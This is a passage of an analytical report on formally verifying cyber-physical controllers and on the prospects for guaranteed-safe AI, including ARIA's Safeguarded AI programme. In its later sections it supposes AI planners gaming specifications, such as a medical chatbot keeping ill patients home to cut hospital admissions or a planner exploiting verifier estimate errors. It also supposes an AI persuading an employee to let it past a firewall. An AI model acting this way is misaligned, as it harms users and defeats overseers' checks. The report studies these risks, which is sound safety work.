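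Researchers have made progress on translating models into formal languages. *The Refinement Calculus of Reactive Systems Toolset* (2017) translated a Toyota fuel-control model into the language of Isabelle, which processed the file in about 15 seconds. Simulations of the translated model gave essentially the same results as Simulink. *Mars 2.0* (2024) reports similar agreement for another engine model translated into a different formal language. Matching simulations are good evidence, but not proof, that a translation is right. The lack of a formal meaning is therefore a smaller obstacle than it was, but a translated model can still be too complicated to verify.

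Verification tools also have their own input languages. When Ford funded a project at RWTH Aachen University to study whether hybrid-systems tools could be useful for cars, the researchers had to convert public test problems for each tool they tried.

### Requirements that nobody has written precisely

Jin and colleagues report that companies usually write requirements in ordinary language, often at a very high level, such as "reduce exhaust gas emissions". There may be no one who has worked out what that means for a particular component. Kapinski and colleagues add that engineers can't predict every interaction between a controller and its surroundings. Engineers also recognise some faults by eye, such as a response that isn't smooth, without having a formula for "smooth".

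Brat, Bushnell and colleagues wanted to verify the autopilot in a simulated airliner at NASA, a Simulink model with about 5,700 blocks, but the model had no written requirements (*Verifying the Safety of a Flight-Critical System*, 2015). Starting from aviation regulations and pilot training manuals, they reduced 88 general requirements to 20 properties that they could try to check.

One property was that the guidance system must be able to climb at a defined rate, "to be limited by minimum and maximum engine performance and airspeeds". This has at least two meanings:

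- The aircraft must always climb when commanded, but only as fast as the engines allow.
- The aircraft must climb as commanded only if the engines can achieve the commanded rate.

If the pilot asks for more than the engines can deliver, an autopilot that does nothing violates the first version but satisfies the second. The team chose the first version after consulting an aerospace engineer.

The NASA team still didn't verify the physics. They proved that the autopilot sends a pitch-up command when the aircraft is climbing too slowly, but assumed that this command makes it climb faster. Twelve of the 20 requirements needed assumptions about the physics.

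### The Toyota powertrain benchmark

Toyota engineers published a set of engine models in 2014 to show researchers what industrial problems look like. The controller in these models must keep the air-fuel ratio, which affects emissions and fuel consumption, near a target that is usually 14.7. It has four modes, for starting, normal driving, high power and sensor failure.

The set contains three models. The most detailed one includes lookup tables and delays, such as the time that exhaust gas takes to reach the sensor. The simplest uses only polynomial equations. Deshmukh, Ito and colleagues (2015), in *Piecewise-Affine Approximations for a Powertrain Control Verification Benchmark*, explain what they changed to make an engine model suitable for existing tools:

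| In the engine | In the simplified model |
|---|---|
| Lookup tables | Polynomials |
| Fuel puddles, exhaust delay and sensor lag | Removed or roughly approximated |
| Controller acts at fixed intervals | Controller acts continuously |
| Throttle angle varies | Fixed at 15 degrees |
| Engine speed varies | Fixed at about 1,900 revolutions per minute |

This left four state variables, but the equations were still nonlinear. To use tools for linear systems, they divided the possible states into regions and approximated the equations in each region with linear ones. With an error tolerance of 0.01 for each nonlinear expression, their more accurate method could produce up to 28,000 regions. A tolerance of 0.001 raised this to 15 billion. Many of these regions are empty, and a tool might avoid generating the ones it never reaches, but even with four variables, the computation needed grows quickly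 with accuracy.

In 2015, *Meeting a Powertrain Verification Challenge*, by Duggirala, Fan and colleagues, reported the first proof about a model from the set. The proof was for the simplest model and used a tool called C2E2, which simulates the engine from selected starting states and calculates how quickly nearby trajectories can move apart. C2E2 uses that rate to enlarge each simulated run into a region that covers all the neighbouring runs. If the region is too large to settle the question, C2E2 starts again with more closely spaced simulations.

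Each successful proof took 10 to 12 minutes and about 50 simulations. One proof showed that in normal driving, the air-fuel ratio stays within 2 per cent of its target from one to four seconds after the throttle opens. C2E2 also found that the ratio breaks the same limit during startup. But the proofs cover only two families of driver behaviour, and C2E2 couldn't handle the lookup tables and delays in the more detailed models.

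In *Statistical verification of the Toyota powertrain control verification benchmark* (2017), Roohi, Wang and colleagues analysed the benchmark's most detailed model by running many simulations of code generated from it. Their statistical conclusion applies to at least 98 per cent of the possible initial operating conditions. It is weaker than a proof but concerns a more realistic model of the engine.

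*Probabilistic Conformance for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) compared a detailed engine model with a simplified one and found that the air-fuel ratio usually takes longer to reach the desired range in the detailed model. A time limit proved for the simplified model may therefore be false for the detailed one, and so may any safety claim that depends on it.

Kapinski and colleagues wrote in 2016 that no mature tool could verify detailed industrial models that include plant behaviour such as engine dynamics. In 2020, Müller, Mitsch and colleagues still described engineering support for verifying cyber-physical systems as in its infancy. Tools have improved since, but the largest problem in the 2026 competition for nonlinear systems had only 15 state variables.

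### Skills, certification and incentives

Gleirscher and Marmsoler's respondents rated scalability as the toughest obstacle, followed by skills and education. Proofs about physics need an unusually wide range of skills. *Collaborative Verification-Driven Engineering of Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch, Passmore and Platzer, 2014) describes teams that include specialists in robotics, control theory, software, logic and algebra. They need algebra specialists because the arithmetic is often the bottleneck. Basic training is a problem too. In the survey by Zheng and colleagues, three of the ten self-described developers couldn't correctly explain the terms "verification" and "validation".

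Certification gives companies little reason to acquire these skills. For the most critical programs, DO-178C, the main standard for airliner software, requires tests showing that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself. If a program brakes when "the train is too close or the radio has failed", three tests are enough: one with neither condition true, and one with each condition true alone.

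This measure doesn't apply to a plant, because a differential equation has no such decisions. Jin and colleagues point out that the car industry nevertheless uses it for controllers, but question whether it is enough for cyber-physical systems.

A supplement called DO-333 lets aircraft developers replace some reviews and tests with formal proof. They must justify the method and still run tests on the target computer. The supplement is most useful for proofs that code meets its requirements. A proof about an aircraft's motion mainly shows that the requirements themselves are right, so it would replace few software tests.

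ISO 26262, the standard for road vehicles, "recommends" formal verification at the two highest of its four safety levels, but "highly recommends" tests based on the requirements at every level. Gleirscher and Marmsoler found that private interest was the strongest motive for using formal methods and regulators were a minor one. They expect regulators to have more influence if standards ever require proof. But the present rules can't fully explain why proofs about physics are rarer than proofs about software, since companies can comply without either.

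Incentives may explain more of industry's low use of verification. Faulty chips are expensive to replace; for example, an error in the Pentium's division circuit cost Intel 475 million dollars in 1994. A car maker can often correct engine software at a garage or over the air, so it may have less reason to pay for a proof. The return on that proof is also uncertain if the model leaves out much of the engine.

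In a survey by Zheng and colleagues, all but one of the respondents rejected the view that simulation is enough. About 91 per cent agreed that the state of the art was to run the real system repeatedly, watch what it did and adjust it. This is slow, and most respondents spent between 30 and 60 per cent of development time on debugging. It can also miss faults. Zheng and colleagues mention a self-driving car that nearly collided in a 2007 competition because of a bug that more than 300 miles of test driving hadn't revealed. The route planner had set a sharp turn that the steering couldn't follow at that speed.

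### Searching for failures

Companies increasingly use falsification, a method between ordinary simulation and proof. A program searches for a run that violates a requirement, using a robustness score to decide where to look next. The score is positive if a run satisfies the requirement and negative if the run violates it, and the score's size measures the margin.

Kapinski and colleagues demonstrate this on a fuel controller like the one in the benchmark. The requirement is that the air-fuel ratio λ stays within 2 per cent of its target from 11 to 50 seconds after the start. With a target of 14.7, the score is the smallest value during that time of

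0.02 − |λ − 14.7|/14.7.

Suppose that in three runs the ratio never rises above its target and has these lowest values:

| Lowest ratio | Largest deviation | Score | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14.6 | 0.7% | 0.013 | Satisfied |
| 14.5 | 1.4% | 0.006 | Satisfied |
| 14.3 | 2.7% | −0.007 | Violated |

An ordinary test would report only that the first two runs passed. The score also shows that the second came closer to failing, so an optimisation program can try similar inputs next. The program continues until the score becomes negative or the computing time runs out.

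In the demonstration, the search could vary the engine speed, the strength and timing of repeated presses on the accelerator, and an error of up to 1 per cent in the air-fuel sensor. If the sensor reads 1 per cent too high, a controller that relies on it will keep the real ratio about 1 per cent too low, which is half of the allowance. The program S-TaLiRo found a violation in about 400 seconds, and another program, Breach, found one in about 30 seconds.

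Duggirala and colleagues had proved a 2 per cent limit for normal driving. This does not contradict the later result, because they used a simpler engine model and their requirement gave the controller a second to recover after the throttle opened.

Falsification works with lookup tables, delays and old code because it only needs to run the model. *Simulation-Guided Verification and Validation for Large-Scale Automotive Control Systems*, a Toyota talk by Ito, reports promising results in cases where formal methods couldn't be applied. But if the search finds nothing, the system may still be unsafe. The optimiser may have searched in the wrong place, or a driver may use the accelerator in a way the search didn't allow.

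Hybrid-systems verification still needs a precise requirement, although software can help to write one. Jin and colleagues describe a technique in which an engineer supplies a template such as "the ratio stays within x per cent of its target". The program uses simulations to propose a value for x, searches for a run that exceeds this limit, and loosens the limit if it finds one. The resulting requirement describes how the controller already behaves, so an engineer has to check that this behaviour is correct. Otherwise, an existing fault can become part of the requirement.

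### What cheaper proofs would change

The NASA study shows how much work would remain if proofs cost nothing. Brat and colleagues estimated their effort in person-months:

| Work | Effort |
|---|---|
| Building tools | 0.50 |
| Preparing the models | 0.50 |
| Finding the properties | 0.25 |
| Expressing them formally | 0.50 |
| Stating assumptions about the physics | 0.50 |
| Dividing the proofs into parts | 0.25 |
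| Verification | 0.20 |
| Safety case | 0.50 |

Verification was already automatic and took 6 per cent of the total. AI could also build tools, translate Simulink models and divide proofs into parts. If it did all of this instantly, it would save 1.45 of the 3.2 months. The proportion saved would be higher for a system whose physics is part of the proof, because people have usually had to find the invariants themselves.

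AI would therefore help most with the shortage of proof skills. It would also help with awkward models, since a program can do tedious work such as going through the 361 cells of a lookup table, but some industrial models would remain intractable.

An engineer would still have to choose between the two meanings of the climbing requirement, and somebody would still have to measure how the real engine behaves.

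If proofs cost less, companies would have more reason to try them, especially those that now spend half their development time on debugging. But lower costs wouldn't change what standards accept. A company that must run the same tests either way saves nothing on certification by adding a proof, so to justify the proof it would have to expect to find faults that the tests miss.

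## What changes when the controller is a general-purpose AI?

An engine controller has a few sensors, four modes and a target air-fuel ratio of 14.7. A general-purpose AI may write software and answer medical questions on the same day, and its developers don't know in advance what people will ask it to do. The form of the train's theorem, init → [(ctrl; plant)∗] safe, still makes sense for such a system, but every part is harder to specify.

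### A planner finds the model's mistakes

Unlike a brake, a planner that picks the plan with the lowest estimated risk in effect searches for errors in the equations behind those estimates, as with the hundred equally risky routes. The problem grows with the number of plans the planner compares.

Suppose a planner has 1,000 plans that would all achieve its goal, and each carries a 10 per cent risk of serious harm. The model's risk estimates are right on average, but they contain independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. A verifier rejects any plan with an estimated risk above 5 per cent, so it ought to reject all of them. This is what happens instead:

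| Plans compared | Lowest estimated risk, on average | Chance that at least one plan passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 0.6% |
| 10 | 6.9% | 6% |
| 100 | 5.0% | 46% |
| 1,000 | 3.5% | 99.8% |

The model is equally accurate in every row. With 1,000 plans, the planner almost always finds one that passes despite having twice the permitted risk, and this happens without any intention to deceive.

Real plans differ in risk, so the search tends to find a plan that is slightly safer than average. If the true risks have a mean of 10 per cent and a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, the plan with the lowest estimate has, on average, a true risk of 8.6 per cent but an estimated risk of only 2.8 per cent.

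One remedy is to check the chosen plan with a second model. If all the plans carry a 10 per cent risk, the second model's estimate for the chosen plan will be about 10 per cent, provided its errors are independent of the first model's. But two models trained on the same data may share errors.

A limit on the error that holds for every plan is safer. If engineers know that no estimate is more than 8 points too low, they can add 8 points to each one. The verifier then rejects all 1,000 plans, and would reject all of them even if there were a million. Over-approximation protects the train in the same way. But the verifier would also reject a plan correctly estimated to have no risk.

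### Effects that depend on the reader

The train's controller outputs an acceleration, and the equations of motion give its effect. ACAS X can issue 16 different advisories for a single intruder. A general-purpose AI that answers in 20 words from a vocabulary of 10,000 has 10⁸⁰ possible outputs. Most are nonsense, and the effect of the rest depends on who reads them and why.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, give the example of an AI that rewrites a text. It may be helping someone writing in a second language or a plagiarist. The request and the output can be identical in both cases, so a program that checks only those can't tell the cases apart.

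A general-purpose AI's work on one task can be verified without a proof that covers its other abilities, so generality alone is not the obstacle. For example, Dalrymple and colleagues sketch an application in which AI translates programs from one language to another. The specification requires the new program to do the same as the old one and to have no security holes of certain kinds. The world model only has to include some conditions on the program's inputs and a description of what an attacker can do. The proofs about Signal's encryption code worked in much the same way. The difficulty begins when the specification concerns outcomes, such as whether patients who follow the AI's advice recover.

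### People who react

An AI that many people use can change the rules that its model describes, whereas a train changes its own position but not the laws of motion. Suppose a motorway journey takes 40 minutes, and a back road takes 20 minutes plus one minute for every 50 cars on it. If a navigation app with 100 users sends them all down the back road, they arrive in 22 minutes. With 3,000 users, the journey takes 80 minutes.

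Engineers can include this feedback in the model and find that the app should send at most 1,000 cars down the back road. But the model now assumes that drivers obey the app. If they learn that it is spreading them out and start to second-guess it, the model is wrong again. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that developers should expect such shifts, because using powerful AI is likely to create unprecedented situations.

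The surroundings may also include attackers and other AIs. Engineers can already account for opponents in proofs, as in the ACAS X games, but those proofs require a limit on the intruder's acceleration. There is no comparable limit on how persuasive a message can be. Attacks on software are easier to handle, because a proof can cover every input an attacker might send, but it protects only the program it describes. Proving that a program can't damage any other system would require a model of all those systems.

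### What would the safety property be?

The train's safety property, z ≤ m, compares two numbers its computer already has. Dalrymple and colleagues contrast such properties with a requirement that a chatbot never give "harmful" advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the recipient, and people disagree about borderline cases. Developers could instead require that the AI never give advice it believes to be harmful, but they would need a reliable way to read its beliefs.

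Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, uses information theory to argue that any specification of harm must be incomplete. An incomplete specification can still be useful, as z ≤ m is even though it doesn't cover the train's doors. Incompleteness becomes more dangerous when a planner optimises for the specification.

For example, developers of a medical chatbot might measure harm by how many users go to hospital within a week. Good advice would probably reduce this number, but so would persuading seriously ill people to stay at home, and a planner that looks for the lowest number may find that strategy. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being reliable when it becomes a target. Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that a specification may need to be highly accurate if the AI is good at planning.

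They also require that a system can satisfy its specification completely, which removes the incentive to go beyond it. A train that stops ten metres short of its limit gains nothing by stopping twenty metres short. Similarly, "at most five admissions per thousand users" gives a system less reason to keep cutting admissions than "as few admissions as possible". But keeping ill people at home may still be the easiest way to stay within the limit.

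Specifying the whole system instead of its parts sometimes helps. Engineers can state that a car must not hit anyone, even though nobody can fully specify its vision software, because that would require defining a pedestrian in terms of camera pixels. Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications from level 0, which means no specification, to level 7, which covers everything people might want in every context. Hand-written rules for limited properties, like the train's, are at level 3.

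### Nowhere to stop

A train can halt when it detects a fault, but a self-driving car on a motorway can't safely switch its controller off. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore call for a trustworthy backup that can bring the system to a safe state. For a general-purpose AI, the right backup depends on the task. If the AI is balancing a power grid, the backup has to keep the grid balanced. If it's halfway through moving a hospital's records to a new database, both stopping and continuing may lose data. An AI that does many such tasks may need a separate backup for each, with its own proof.

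They also suggest deploying an AI for a fixed period, after which it shuts down or enters a safe mode unless it passes verification again. A shorter period makes the proof easier because it has to cover less of the future. But the AI still needs a safe mode, and a message it sends during that period may have effects for years.

### Dickson and Omohundro

Critics see such differences as reasons to doubt the whole approach. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, which defends the approach, names Andrew Dickson's critique as one of the two most substantive. Dickson argued in 2024 that formal verification will not provide strong guarantees about how AI behaves in the physical world, and that at best it will provide guarantees about rough approximations of that behaviour over short periods.

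Dickson gives the example of the Mars rover Perseverance, whose engineers verified software for the landing, but the proof did not cover the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly a fifth of the risk to software. Perfect software would therefore reduce the failure rate only from about 50 per cent to about 40.

Dickson also argues that the most worrying dangers are too complicated to model. Proving that a new virus is harmless would require simulating its effects on a human body over years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a body has about 36 trillion cells. Researchers also lack the data needed to start such a simulation. Mapping a millionth of a human brain produced 1.4 petabytes of data, so a whole brain would need 1.4 million petabytes.

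Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote the guaranteed-safe AI paper, replied that a proof doesn't need a simulation. For a weight on a spring, described by mx″ = −kx, the total energy mv²/2 + kx²/2 never changes, which limits how far the weight can move at any future time. The constant energy is an invariant, like those in the train's proof. The earlier barrier argument about insulin also covered a range of patients with two equations, without modeling cells, so Dickson demands more detail than some claims require. But Omohundro's example works because the spring has a conserved quantity, and nobody has found anything comparable for a body with a viral infection.

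On synthetic DNA, Omohundro responded by proposing a different property, that a synthesis machine refuses any sequence without a digital signature from an authority that has approved it. Engineers can specify this precisely because it concerns cryptography and tamper-proof hardware. The authority would still have to judge which sequences are dangerous, and might get it wrong. The proposal would be a useful safety measure, but it doesn't answer Dickson's objection to the more ambitious application that Dalrymple and colleagues describe, in which an AI verifies that a sequence's risk is below some bound.

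Omohundro also gave bridges as an example. Engineers have design rules with known limits, and bridges that follow them often last for generations. An AI could design a bridge and prove that it obeys the rules. A critic replied that the rules work because engineers want their bridges to stand. Someone who wanted a bridge to collapse could obey every rule and exploit whatever the rules leave out, much as the planner with 1,000 plans exploits errors in its risk estimates. Omohundro agreed that today's engineering practices are unlikely to withstand powerful adversaries, but concluded that this makes formal proof more necessary.

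They also disagreed about how much AI would help. Omohundro cited experts who expected AI to prove theorems as well as a person with a PhD by 2026, and it now does. Dickson accepted that AI would help with proofs but expected it to help much less with models and specifications, which remain the harder part.

Dickson's last objection is that a buyer who receives a valid proof about a machine can't easily tell whether it describes the machine in front of them. Users of a chatbot on a distant server can't check at all. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan for ARIA's programme, lists this as an open problem. Cryptography may help link a proof to a particular piece of software, but inspectors may still have to examine the hardware.

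### How far the authors' replies succeed

Dalrymple and colleagues answer the objection that the world is too complex to model by saying that the model can include its own uncertainty, so that a poor model leads to a weak guarantee instead of a false one. This works if someone can justify the amount of uncertainty, as engineers can for a brake by testing it, but it fails for dangers that nobody included, like the broken sanders at Talerddig. If the AI is a planner, the stated uncertainty must also cover the model's error for the plan it chooses, which may be the plan where that error is largest.

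Human behaviour can be modelled as nondeterministic, which works well when safety doesn't depend on people's choices. The signature rule for DNA holds whatever a customer types, just as the pacemaker's lower rate limit holds for any heart rhythm.

Nondeterminism works badly for advice. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asks how anyone could produce a sound over-approximation of human psychology. In a model where readers can do anything, no message is safe, just as no moving train is safe in a model where anyone can step onto the track. Even not replying is unsafe, because the reader might then do something harmful. Ammann mentions a better kind of specification, which limits the probability of harm relative to what would have happened if the AI had done nothing. But this requires estimating how likely people are to act in each case, which nondeterminism was meant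 to avoid.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, accurate world models must be possible. This shows that some features of the world are predictable, but a safety proof has to cover every way harm could occur, while an AI needs to find only one plan that works. The AI's knowledge may also be stored in billions of numbers that nobody can interpret.

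Their most general reply is that every safety method rests on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes them explicit. This is a good answer to people who would rely on testing instead, because they also assume that future conditions will resemble the test. People can inspect and challenge a written assumption, but it may still be false. Methods also differ in how much they assume. A switch that cuts a robot's power when it leaves a room relies on detecting where the robot is, whereas a proof that the robot's advice is harmless requires a model of everyone it might talk to.

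### The dependability engineers' view

Bloomfield and Rushby, who specialise in the assurance of critical systems, call proposals for guaranteed-safe AI "speculative". Testing alone can't establish the tiny failure rates that critical systems such as train control need. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that engineers also need a nearly complete understanding of how the system works, which machine learning doesn't provide.

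They give an example, which they attribute to Koopman, of why good test results may mislead. Each of these systems fails once in a million uses on average:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Number of faults | 100 | 100,000 |
| Each fault causes a failure once in | 100 million uses | 100 billion uses |
| Faults found after a billion uses | All, almost certainly | About 1,000 |

If the developers fix every fault they find, system A will almost never fail, while system B will still have 99 per cent of its faults and fail about as often as before. General-purpose AI is probably more like system B, because people use it in so many different ways. Bloomfield and Rushby expect minor failures to become rarer as models improve, but see little reason to expect the same of serious ones.

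They therefore recommend trusting the AI as little as possible and surrounding it with simpler systems that check its actions. These guards should be outside the AI, because guards inside it may share its mistakes. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, describe the aim as "safe use of AI" rather than "safe AI".

The same problems limit Bloomfield and Rushby's own approach, because a guard also needs a model of the world. They consider an accurate model nearly impossible to build for a general-purpose tool when nobody knows how people will use it. They want developers to give companies ways to add guards for particular applications, where the hazards can be listed. For the remaining risk, they recommend resilience, which means watching for damage to society and preparing to recover from it. They acknowledge that resilience isn't enough for irreversible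 harm.

Their opinion that language models were already approaching the limits of scaling has dated quickly, but the argument about guards doesn't depend on it, because a more capable AI still needs a check that doesn't share its errors.

The two camps are closer than the word "speculative" suggests, since guaranteed-safe AI also places a checker between the AI and the world, and adds a backup. They disagree mainly about how much of the world a checker can model. To keep a drone inside a permitted area, a checker needs only the drone's position, which conventional equipment can measure. To decide whether an essay will mislead voters, it would need to model far more, and Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that any checker could provide strong assurance about that.

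### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The British research agency ARIA set out to try these ideas in practice with a £59 million programme that began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the applications part was meant to use AI in real cyber-physical systems with quantitative safety guarantees, and so demonstrate a much less risky way to deploy AI than a general-purpose chat service. ARIA originally also hoped to build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs.

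The programme changed direction in November 2025. David "davidad" Dalrymple, then its director and a lead author of the guaranteed-safe AI paper, explains the change in the interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). ARIA had been about to select a team to develop specialised AI that could use the programme's mathematical tools. Dalrymple stopped the selection because every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than expected, and many of the abilities the team would have worked on now seemed likely to be developed without it. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for this work to the tools themselves, and widened their purpose beyond controlling physical systems to include verifying software and hardware.

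In 2026, ARIA also cancelled the planned second phase of cyber-physical applications, but the first-phase projects continue to their scheduled end. In one of them, the company HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes.

ARIA's stated reason was again the speed of AI progress. The programme had thought it possible that developers would not make high-risk AI openly available, but ARIA now believes this is false. Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, adds that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. The programme therefore emphasises making society resilient to AI more than controlling how people deploy it.

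The May 2026 plan starts with cybersecurity. It cites the HACMS helicopter as evidence that verified software can withstand skilled attackers, and predicts that AI will extend such proofs to larger systems. A call for proposals, open until 1 July 2026, invited some teams to build and verify security-critical components and others to attack them. Dalrymple had earlier suggested a verified firewall for power grids and water systems, whose connections have moved from dedicated wires to the internet.

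ARIA cancelled the second phase before any team had started it, so these decisions don't show that guarantees for cyber-physical AI are impossible. The cancellation also means the programme will provide less evidence than planned about AI that controls physical systems.

Cybersecurity also avoids many of the difficulties described above, although ARIA doesn't give this as a reason. The firewall's environment consists largely of messages, a proof can cover all of them, and engineers can write down which ones it must block. One commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* objects that better software security, though welcome, is "not really an AI safety agenda". That is too dismissive, because a verified firewall would block a hostile AI as well as a human attacker, but it would not stop an AI that persuades an employee to let it in.

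Ammann's plan keeps cyber-physical systems as a later target, for example in energy, transport and medical devices. It does not commit to another call for applications in 2027, which would depend on progress.
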